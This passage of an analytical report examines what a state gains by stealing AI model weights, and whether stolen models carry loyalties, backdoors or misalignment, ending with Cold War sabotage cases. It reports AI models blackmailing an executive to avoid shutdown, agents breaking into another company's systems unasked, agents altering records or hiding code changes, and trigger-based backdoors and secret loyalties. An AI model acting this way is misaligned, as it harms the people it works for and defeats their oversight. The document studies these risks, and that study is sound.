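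The fivefold gain would probably shrink on the way to the captor. AI research consists partly of thinking and programming, which a model can speed up, and partly of running experiments, which take as long as the chips take. If p is the share of research time that the model can speed up and m is how much faster it makes that share, research as a whole goes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/m)

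Suppose m is 5, so the model makes the work it can speed up go five times as fast. If that is half of the work, research as a whole goes only 1.7 times as fast, and five months with the stolen model produce about eight months' worth of research. If it is four fifths of the work, five months produce about fourteen months' worth. A captor that is short of chips spends more time waiting for experiments, so p, the share of its work that the model can speed up, is lower than the owner's, and it gains less from the same model.

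The weights might also contain some of the owner's methods. Banerjee thinks a thief would normally learn little beyond the architecture, but he allows that a thief could get more by questioning a model that the company had trained on its internal documents, or one that kept learning from its work there. A commenter on his post doubts this because current models don't seem to have been trained on their makers' secrets. The commenter is probably right about models sold to the public. But an assistant that a company trained on its own code for its own engineers would be a much better source, which is another reason for a thief to prefer internal models.

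Stolen weights are also more useful than a customer account for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Developers now hide much of their models' reasoning from customers to make distillation harder. A captor with the weights can read all of that reasoning and generate as many examples as its chips can produce, and the developer can't cut off access. The Cipher Brief lists training data among the things Chinese developers could get from internal models, and distillation may be the most practical way to turn a stolen model into a better domestic one.

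### How quickly the advantage runs out

A stolen model gives the captor an advantage only until it could have downloaded something as good. A simple formula gives the length of that advantage in months:

useful lead = G + R − D

G is the time from a model's release until an open-weight model equals it. R is how long before that release the captor took the model. D is the time the captor needs to put the model into service, including finding machines, writing the missing software and checking that the model is safe to use.

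The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If this gap in months, G, is 4 and the captor needs two months to get the model running, a model taken on the day of its release gives a useful lead of 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 months. One taken three months before release gives 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 months. One taken two months after release gives no lead, because an equivalent open-weight model would come out just as the stolen copy was ready to use.

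But G is uncertain, and most other estimates are higher. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it was about eight months behind the frontier. On hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 sets of tests and reports a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The table shows the useful lead for each estimate if D is two months.

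| Estimate of G | G in months | Useful lead if taken at release | If taken three months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 | 7 to 8 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | 6 | 9 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 | 9 to 11 |

The higher figures are probably more accurate for a captor that wants the system for demanding work. A developer can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its model look better than it is. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap on real tasks is probably larger still, because the big developers of closed models have more varied data and more customer feedback. However, hosting companies introduce faults that would make open models look worse than they are, particularly on private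 tests.

All these estimates are also backward-looking, because they measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones. A thief wants to know how long open developers will take to match a closed model released today. If open developers are falling further behind, G is larger than the estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, but AISI finds that the gap in hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months it was for earlier open models.

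A single release can also close a lead faster than the average suggests. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8, finished ahead of it in a text ranking by Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the six-to-twelve-month lead that American officials had relied on might have collapsed. The headline overstates the change, because Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June, and users' votes are a poor measure of hacking or research ability. But anyone who had stolen Opus 4.8 that spring for ordinary office work would have had little advantage left by August.

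D matters as much as G. If a captor took a model at release and spent six months checking it for sabotage, its useful lead would be minus two months on Epoch's figure for G, and it would have done better to wait for a comparable free model. The same checks would be much less of a problem for a captor that stole the model well before release.

### What a count of months leaves out

The formula's most important omission is the captor's supply of chips. If a stolen model needs eight accelerators per copy, as Kimi K3 does in AMD's setup, a captor with eight accelerators can run one copy, while a captor with 100,000 can run 12,500. The formula gives both the same lead, even though the second can do far more with the model. But a state with that many accelerators can probably train good models itself, so it has less need to steal one. China comes closest to having both the need and the means, since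 its models are near the frontier and its companies are short of the best chips.

For such a state, G isn't quite the right comparison either, because the captor's best alternative may be a closed model of its own that is better than anything free. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments either say China already has hacking models comparable to the American ones or expect it to have them in slightly less than a year. If China already has such models, a stolen American one would help its hackers very little.

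The formula also leaves out what the captor produces while the lead lasts. If the captor uses the model for two months to find flaws in a rival's telephone network, those flaws remain useful until somebody repairs them, however good the free models have become. Research results also remain useful after the lead ends. A short lead can therefore have lasting effects if the captor knows from the first day exactly what it wants to do with the model.

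For routine work, a lead may be worth little even while it lasts. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* observes that some users need only a certain level of ability, and that once an open model reaches it, a better one adds little for them. A ministry that wants its documents translated is probably such a user. But an intelligence service trying to break into a well-defended network still has reason to want a slightly better model, because it may succeed where the open one fails.

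The formula also doesn't cover repeated theft. A captor with lasting access to a developer's network could take each new model as it appeared and stay about D months behind the owner, however large G was. Banerjee thinks a thief may get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security after a theft, but he wouldn't be surprised if a thief got many. The leading companies are reportedly at or slightly below SL3, so a capable state could quite conceivably steal from them repeatedly.

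Nevo thought that stealing models might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is hard to reconcile with gaps of four to ten months. It might have been true of a country with no AI industry when there were no good open models to download, but such a country can now download Kimi K3. Today, a single theft would have to speed up the attacker's research considerably to advance it by years.

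Khanna's warning is therefore about right for the quality of the best model each side can use. A theft could erase that part of America's lead within weeks, at least for the captor's spies and hackers, and the lead wouldn't return until the owner brought out a better model. The theft wouldn't change America's advantage in chips.

### What rivals already give away

The United States would gain especially little from stealing a Chinese model. In its table of scores from spring 2026, Epoch AI gives 149.1 points to Qwen 3.6 Plus, an Alibaba model available only through Alibaba's service, and 151.6 to Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download. The margins of error overlap, so the two were roughly equal, and a thief who took Alibaba's model would have gained nothing that showed up in the scores. Stealing GPT-5.5 Pro, the best American model in the table, would have brought a gain of almost eight points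 over Kimi K2.6, since it scored 159.4.

A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, though much of the use is hard to track. Users like the models' low price, near-frontier performance and the freedom to adapt them. The report also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance.

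In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the AI model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so the model could work out each flaw from its repair. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do the same without stealing anything from an AI company.

China's armed forces used free American models in the same way when American models were better. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) examined patents, purchasing records and academic papers from the People's Liberation Army and the Chinese defence industry. In one paper from June 2024, researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting a Llama model with 13 billion weights to analyse public information for military intelligence. They claimed the model could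 also help with planning, training simulations and command decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them in a Chinese military institute.

Haver thinks the Chinese military very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and is probably using them for intelligence work. The evidence for the intelligence work is thinner, because it rests on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek-based tool. Contractors have good reason to exaggerate, and Haver didn't try to verify what their products could do. Still, it makes sense for a military to prefer a good domestic model to a foreign one it has to adapt in secret.

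Much of what held the Chinese military back had little to do with model quality. The researchers who adapted Llama warned that current language models invent facts too often for direct use in intelligence. Others complained in 2023 that they had too little specialised material to train on, partly because it is awkward to put state secrets into a model. In December 2024 a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on training a military model with reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images. A stolen American model might have invented fewer facts, but it would have come without this material. A military still has to collect the data and persuade its officers to use the result, whether it starts from a stolen model or a free one.

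### Discoveries the models have made

A thief who broke into an AI company might find an unpublished discovery by the model that was more valuable than the model itself. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of the American government's most sensitive communications systems to move faster to new encryption. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

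The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms, as Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two standards for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. It is unclear whether the warning concerned anything more. Independent cryptographers judged that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems and only lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics.

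The public evidence therefore doesn't show that anyone has broken a code in use. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA didn't describe any of these methods as broken, and that the government doesn't currently approve any of them for its national security systems. The NSA referred to companies in the plural, though, so other discoveries may well exist.

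CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* concludes that any new code-breaking method the companies discover may be vulnerable to theft. Such a method would be much easier to steal than a model. It might fit into a few pages of mathematics, so limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop the theft, and an engineer could memorize the main idea. The captor wouldn't need to run the model, though using the method might still take a lot of computing power.

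A stolen model loses its advantage when a free one catches up, while a method of breaking codes works until the other side changes its encryption, as with the Enigma codebooks. That change can take years. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Some equipment has encryption that can't be changed, so the owner has to replace the hardware.

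Even a completed move wouldn't protect messages that an adversary had already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted material now to read later. A state with such an archive could apply a stolen method to years of old traffic, and the owner could do nothing about it. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies need to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". For discoveries of this kind, they would have to protect the models' output just as carefully, including notes and drafts that few people would consider part of an AI system.

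## What it means for an AI system to have a loyalty

A stolen AI model is useful to its captor only if it does what the captor wants. Captured weapons hardly raised this problem. The B-29s at Vladivostok flew for Soviet crews just as they had for American ones. A pilot who changed sides, however, had to convince his new hosts that he was sincere. An AI system resembles both the plane and the pilot. Anyone with the right machines can run it, but training has given it dispositions (tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations), some of which may favour the state or company that made it.

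A practical definition of loyalty depends only on conduct. A system is loyal to a party if its actions serve that party when the party's interests conflict with someone else's, so its conduct reveals its loyalty only when there is such a conflict. Kim Philby headed the anti-Soviet section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, while he spied for the Soviet Union. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) compares his position with that of an AI model that helps analysts decide which reports deserve attention. Much of Philby's daily work presumably served Britain well enough, since MI6 kept promoting him, but it didn't reveal his loyalty. A captor that uses a stolen model to translate weather reports likewise learns nothing about the model's loyalty, however good the translations are.

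The definition doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings. Graves points out that AI models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. But a model with access to secrets and some freedom to act is in much the same position as a human insider and can do the same damage without a motive.

Researchers can measure loyalty by changing who would benefit and keeping everything else the same:

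loyalty to A = P(acts for A when A and the user are in conflict) − P(acts for B when B and the user are in conflict)

P is a probability, and B is a party comparable to A. Suppose a stolen American model works against its user in 30 per cent of conflicts that involve the United States, but in only 2 per cent of matching conflicts that involve France. Its loyalty to the United States is then 28 percentage points. If the figure is 30 per cent for both countries, the model is unreliable but does not favour the United States.

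An AI system's behavior doesn't show who caused it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins. Grok was deferring to Musk whether or not somebody had arranged it. But an adversary who captured such a model would want to know, because a person who can arrange one such habit may have arranged others.

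### Five conditions a captor may meet

A captor whose model acts against its wishes could be dealing with any of five conditions.

| Condition | Who put it there | When it shows | After a change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The developer, deliberately | On forbidden requests, usually whoever makes them | Remains until the captor trains it away; separate filters stay behind |
| Political bias | The developer or its training data, often partly by accident | On certain subjects, sometimes in unrelated work that mentions them | Remains, and can pass to models trained on the answers |
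| Backdoor | Anyone able to alter the training data or the weights | Only when the trigger is present | Remains, though further training may weaken it |
| Secret loyalty | Someone acting for the party it favours | When that party's interests are at stake | Remains, but may have little to act on in its new surroundings |
| Misalignment | Nobody on purpose | When the system's task or goal conflicts with its operator's wishes | Remains, and works against the captor as it did against the owner |

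The last column mostly follows from where the disposition is stored, since a captor that copies the weights also copies whatever training put into them.

Only political bias and secret loyalty can count as loyalty as defined here. A system that refuses a request is following a rule, and a backdoor works for anyone who knows the trigger. Misalignment favours neither side, though an incident it causes may look like betrayal to whoever is running the system.

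### Refusals and political bias in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, shows both a built-in refusal and a bias that affects unrelated work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave the model fifty programming tasks and added irrelevant details, such as where the customer was or who ran the organisation. It ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings. Another language model scored the programs for security, and it was 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code in a sample that a person had also scored.

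With no added detail in the prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent. R1 wrote 250 programs for each wording, so this is about 20 more vulnerable programs than expected at the baseline rate. Among 121 wordings, one gap of that size could be due to chance. But CrowdStrike found that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, which is harder to attribute to chance.

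R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models nearly always wrote it. R1 often planned the whole program in its written reasoning, then ended with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusal must be in the weights, and anyone who downloads or steals such a model gets it too.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train its model to write insecure code, although the code looks like sabotage. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that association may then have made its code worse. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave worse on others. The legal requirement would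 also explain the refusals.

The programs themselves give mixed evidence. R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet that exposed secret values in the text, but the code wasn't valid in the requested language. A spy who wanted a way into the institution would prefer code that ran. For a Uyghur community website, R1 wrote a working application that didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. This crude flaw would be more useful to a spy, although a competent tester would soon find it.

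Comparing these results with R1's code for groups that Beijing doesn't particularly care about would help to separate the explanations. If R1 also writes worse code for a terrorist group, the cause is probably a general association with bad things rather than anything that serves China. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State in its prompts but published no separate rate for it. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, also complained that readers had to guess at some of the comparisons. The published results therefore establish a bias but don't show that it serves anyone.

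*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because ordinary tests reveal it fairly easily. Such tests would catch a model that praises the Communist Party when asked about it, but they are less likely to catch a bias like R1's, which affected the security of a website's login page, where few people would think to check for political bias.

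### Backdoors from 250 documents

Someone other than the owner can also plant a backdoor. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider can post poisoned documents there and hope that a developer picks them up. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested how many documents this would take. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data.

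The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The poisoned models produced normal text until the trigger appeared, then gibberish. The attack worked even on the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for which the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Developers had tended to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

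Gibberish does little harm, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and their effects as low-stakes. Kimi K3 also has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model tested. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They may be right, since the number needed barely changed over a twentyfold range of model sizes, but nobody has shown this for a leading model.

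In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues tested something closer to a dangerous backdoor. They fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The trigger worked, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In another test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A captor's retraining might therefore weaken a backdoor, but the captor couldn't assume it was gone.

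Someone may already have planted a backdoor in a commercial model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and the text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. The backdoor served neither DeepSeek nor China, and a state that stole R1 would have acquired the backdoor too.

A backdoor is also of little use to someone who can't deliver the trigger, and delivering it is hard if the captor keeps the model on a closed network. But a captor that finds the trigger in its own copy may be able to use it against the owner.

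### Secret loyalties

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone has deliberately given a model and that operators, users and auditors don't know about. The principal is whoever the loyalty benefits. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. If xAI's account is right, Grok's deference to Musk wouldn't be a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it.

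The research agenda describes secret loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do. In the narrowest case, one password triggers one fixed action, so the loyalty is hardly distinguishable from a backdoor. In the broadest case, the model looks for chances to help its principal in every task and works out how to take them.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the user held extreme views, acting on them would have helped a particular politician, and the model encouraged violence or sabotage. In the others, the user had no such views or favoured a different politician, and the model refused.

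The models gave the disloyal answer in about 70 per cent of new conversations of the intended kind. They did so in at most 2.5 per cent when the extreme views were absent, and in at most 1 per cent when another politician would benefit. By the measure above, their loyalty was about 70 percentage points. The demonstration used a crude scenario, but it shows that a developer can train a model to distinguish its principal from similar people.

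When Lamerton and Roger left the refusals out of the training data, the model also helped the wrong politicians in 19 per cent of cases, mostly ones who had something in common with the right one. It had apparently learned a loyalty to a type of politician. A state that tried to make a model loyal to its own government might get one that also favoured its allies, or any government with similar politics.

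A simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples to work almost every time, while the loyalty took much longer to install. Broader loyalties are probably even harder to install. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secretly loyal AI could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, including that the principal can train the loyalty it intends. The model has to understand what the principal wants, which is hard if the goal is "help our country" and the situations are unfamiliar.

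Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but might gain them soon. That judgement already looks dated, because by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had coordinated a break-in that nobody had asked for, though not on an attacker's behalf.

Of the five conditions, a broad loyalty would cause a captor the most trouble. It could take effect without a password or any contact with the owner, because the model could detect from its work that a rival was now using it. A loyalty to one executive, however, might stay inactive for years in a foreign ministry that had no dealings with his company.

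### How a disposition passes to another model

A captor's model can also pick up a disposition from a model the captor has never held. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They trained a student model only on the answers that contained nothing but numbers, and the student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

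In the original experiments, this worked only if teacher and student came from the same base model, the general-purpose model from which developers make finished versions. A preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the odd patterns in the numbers are a meaningless by-product of the teacher's particular weights. On this account, a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce the patterns by changing in the same way as the teacher, and so acquires its preference, while a student with different starting weights reproduces them through other changes.

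Later work has weakened this condition but not overturned it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found very faint transfer between small models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. Among students that picked up the preference at all, the typical gain was less than 1 percentage point, compared with 35 points when teacher and student were the same model.

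Backdoors matter to a captor, and they can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent before training. In both experiments, the students had the same base model as their teacher.

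Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in about 50 per cent of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them. They also argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that saves computation by training only a small addition to the model, and that it disappears if the whole model is trained. Tang and colleagues found the effect after training a whole model, but that model had only 160 million weights.

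A company that distils a rival's model through customer accounts usually starts from a different base model, so hidden patterns of this kind pose little risk to it. A captor with stolen weights faces more risk because it might try to clean a suspect model by having it generate harmless-looking text, then training a fresh copy of the same base model on that text. Those conditions are close to the ones in which subliminal learning works best.

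### Misalignment that serves nobody

A system can work against its operator without favouring anyone else. In June 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. As Graves recounts, Claude learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and would shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

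Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar simulations. *Agentic Misalignment* reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 95 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some models also helped with corporate espionage. The researchers built the scenarios to put the model's goal in conflict with its instructions or its survival, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in real workplaces. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

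The Chinese model behaved almost exactly like two of the American ones, which counts against any explanation based on loyalty to a country. According to Graves, Anthropic's more recent explanation is that the models had absorbed decades of fiction in which a computer resists being switched off.

Training has since reduced the problem. *Teaching Claude why*, from Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on similar artificial scenarios, though it still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models. Training on examples in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data. But when Anthropic looked at a wider range of simulated jobs in summer 2026, it found new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

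In July 2026 OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart during a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them joined the attack.

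METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, though an investigator who knew only about the secret messages and the break-in might suspect a foreign intelligence service. The agents had no foreign principal, and no rival state is known to have gained anything. A captor running stolen copies of the same models could face similar behaviour directed at its own networks.

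### A stolen model that refuses weapons work

Suppose a state steals an American model and asks it to help design a missile, and the model refuses. To test whether the model refused out of loyalty, the captor can present the same request as if it came from an American weapons laboratory. If the model still refuses, it is following a rule that happens to protect its owner. If it helps the Americans and refuses everyone else, it is loyal to them, even though it refuses openly.

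A developer may supply its own government with a version of its model that refuses less. A captor who steals the commercial version might then see it decline work that the owner's armed forces routinely do with the government version. This refusal need not be a sign of loyalty, because the commercial version might have refused the owner's forces as well. Either way, the captor can usually remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

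### A student that repeats its teacher's politics

DeepSeek's distilled models are a real example of this case. CrowdStrike tested one of them, based on a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, and found that it showed largely the same biases as R1 and was often more extreme. R1 and the distilled model were built on different base models, so the bias probably passed mainly through the content of R1's answers. A foreign company that distilled R1 could end up with the same biases without anyone in China having planned it.

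A model can repeat a country's views without being loyal to it. A student model might describe Taiwan as Beijing does but still translate Taiwanese documents accurately and write sound code for a Taiwanese bank. Its political views would embarrass its captor but do little else. If it left Chinese cyberattacks out of its security summaries but included Russian ones, it would be serving China against its user, and so would be loyal to China by the definition used here.

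A bias is a secret loyalty only if someone intended it. That intent matters to an investigator, but an analyst who never sees a warning is just as badly served if the bias that suppressed it was accidental. An accidental bias probably follows certain words or topics, so the captor can map it, while a system with a deliberate loyalty may have been instructed to hide it.

### A system that offers itself to a rival

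No AI system is publicly known to have offered itself to a rival state. A human defector such as Viktor Belenko, who flew his MiG-25 to Japan, chooses a new side, finds a way to reach it and brings something of value. To defect, an AI system would have to contact a foreign government without its owner's permission and offer its weights, its owner's secrets or its own labour.

The known incidents show some parts of a loyalty, but none shows a preference for a foreign government. Models in Anthropic's simulations helped with corporate espionage, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

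If a model did offer to work for a rival, the offer could have several causes. Someone working for the rival might have given the model a secret loyalty earlier, in which case it would not be changing sides. The owner might have arranged the offer as bait. Or the model might be misaligned. For instance, it might have learned to avoid being shut down and made the offer because the rival seemed likely to keep it running. It would then serve the rival only as long as doing so helped it avoid shutdown.

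Belenko left the Soviet air force when he landed in Japan. A model that sent its weights abroad would still be running on its owner's machines, and the copy abroad would have exactly the same dispositions as the original. The copy wouldn't have changed sides in the way a person does. It would still leave its operator, now the rival, when another one offered better terms.

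## Systems planted or sabotaged by their owner

In the 1970s the US Department of Commerce discovered that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was buying an embargoed American computer through a company it had set up solely for that purchase. Officials intercepted the shipping container and replaced the computer with sandbags and a note. The economist Gus Weiss describes the episode in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

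The KGB must have known it had failed as soon as somebody opened the container, and it could try again. A computer that worked for six months and then began to make mistakes would have done far more damage. An AI developer that expects a theft has a similar choice between trying to block it and letting the attacker take an altered model. The leading companies reportedly can't keep out a determined state, and an attacker who fails once can come back. An attacker who takes an altered model may waste months on it or build other work on top of it.

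### The Farewell case

From 1970 a KGB unit called Directorate T collected Western technology through field officers known as Line X, who worked from lists of what Soviet planners needed. In the summer of 1981 President Mitterrand of France told Ronald Reagan that French intelligence had a source inside the unit. The source was Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French called Farewell, an engineer who evaluated what Line X brought home. He had photographed about 4,000 documents.

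According to Weiss, the documents named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations in the West and gave more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Line X had obtained between two thirds and three quarters of what the planners had asked for. The documents also listed what Line X still lacked, which was the most useful part for a saboteur.

In January 1982 Weiss, who worked for Reagan's National Security Council, suggested to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the United States supply the missing items itself, altered so that they would look genuine on arrival and fail later. By Weiss's account, the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI did this with help from American companies. Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added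 misleading information about stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence. The CIA also warned allied governments about Line X, which led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources.

Weiss calls the programme a great success that the Soviets never detected. Both claims are difficult to check. The plan was his own idea, and he gives no figures for the damage. Around the time of Weiss's meeting with Casey, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, and the investigation uncovered his spying. The United States therefore lost its source when it needed to know how the altered goods were performing. The KGB also now had good reason to think that the West had the list of technology the Soviets wanted.

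In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, who had also served on the National Security Council, wrote that planted software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, as The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported. This is the most famous claim about the operation, but it doesn't appear in Weiss's article. The software ran pumps, turbines and valves. An opinion piece, The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way*, quotes Reed as saying it was programmed to "go haywire, after a decent interval". A newspaper column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2004) credited Weiss with the explosion.

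Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, called Reed's story rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he agreed that a pipeline exploded but blamed poor construction. He had a motive to deny sabotage, since planted software would have embarrassed the KGB. But Weiss's account also weakens Reed's story, because it mentions the flawed turbines but not an explosion. Weiss would surely have liked to mention one, although the CIA may not have let him. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a blog post about the search for official records, reported that Freedom of Information Act requests had only just been filed. The explosion remains unproven, but the case for the wider operation doesn't depend on it.

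### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, sold cipher machines to governments. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned it. More than 100 countries bought the machines, according to Swissinfo, partly because Switzerland was neutral. The company weakened the ciphers in many of the machines so that its owners could read the buyers' messages.

These machines seemed to work, because an official who tested one would have seen a message turn into apparent nonsense and back again. Finding the weakness took expert cryptographers, and the countries that had the best ones tended to build their own machines. The Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, never became customers.

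The agencies still learned a great deal, including during the crisis that began in 1979 when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020) reports that governments trusted the company for more than five decades. But in 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months because it suspected the machines were rigged, though it reportedly kept buying them.

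Journalists exposed the scheme in February 2020. That November, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known of the foreign agencies' involvement since 1993 and had benefited from the scheme, as AFP's *Swiss spies benefitted from secret CIA encryption firm* (2020) reported. The government said it had learned of the scheme only in late 2019.

### The Double-Cross system

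During the Second World War, Britain caught nearly all the spies that Germany sent there and made some of them work for British intelligence. Wulf Schmidt, for example, parachuted into Britain in September 1940 and was caught within a day. He then sent radio messages to Germany until May 1945 while the British controlled him. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee decided what these double agents could report.

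The agents had to send a lot of true information, or the Germans would have stopped trusting them. British codebreakers could read much of German intelligence's radio traffic, so the committee could see which stories the Germans believed. A single escape could have exposed the other agents. In January 1941 a captured agent called Gösta Caroli attacked his guard and rode off on a stolen motorcycle with a canoe, hoping to cross the North Sea, but he failed.

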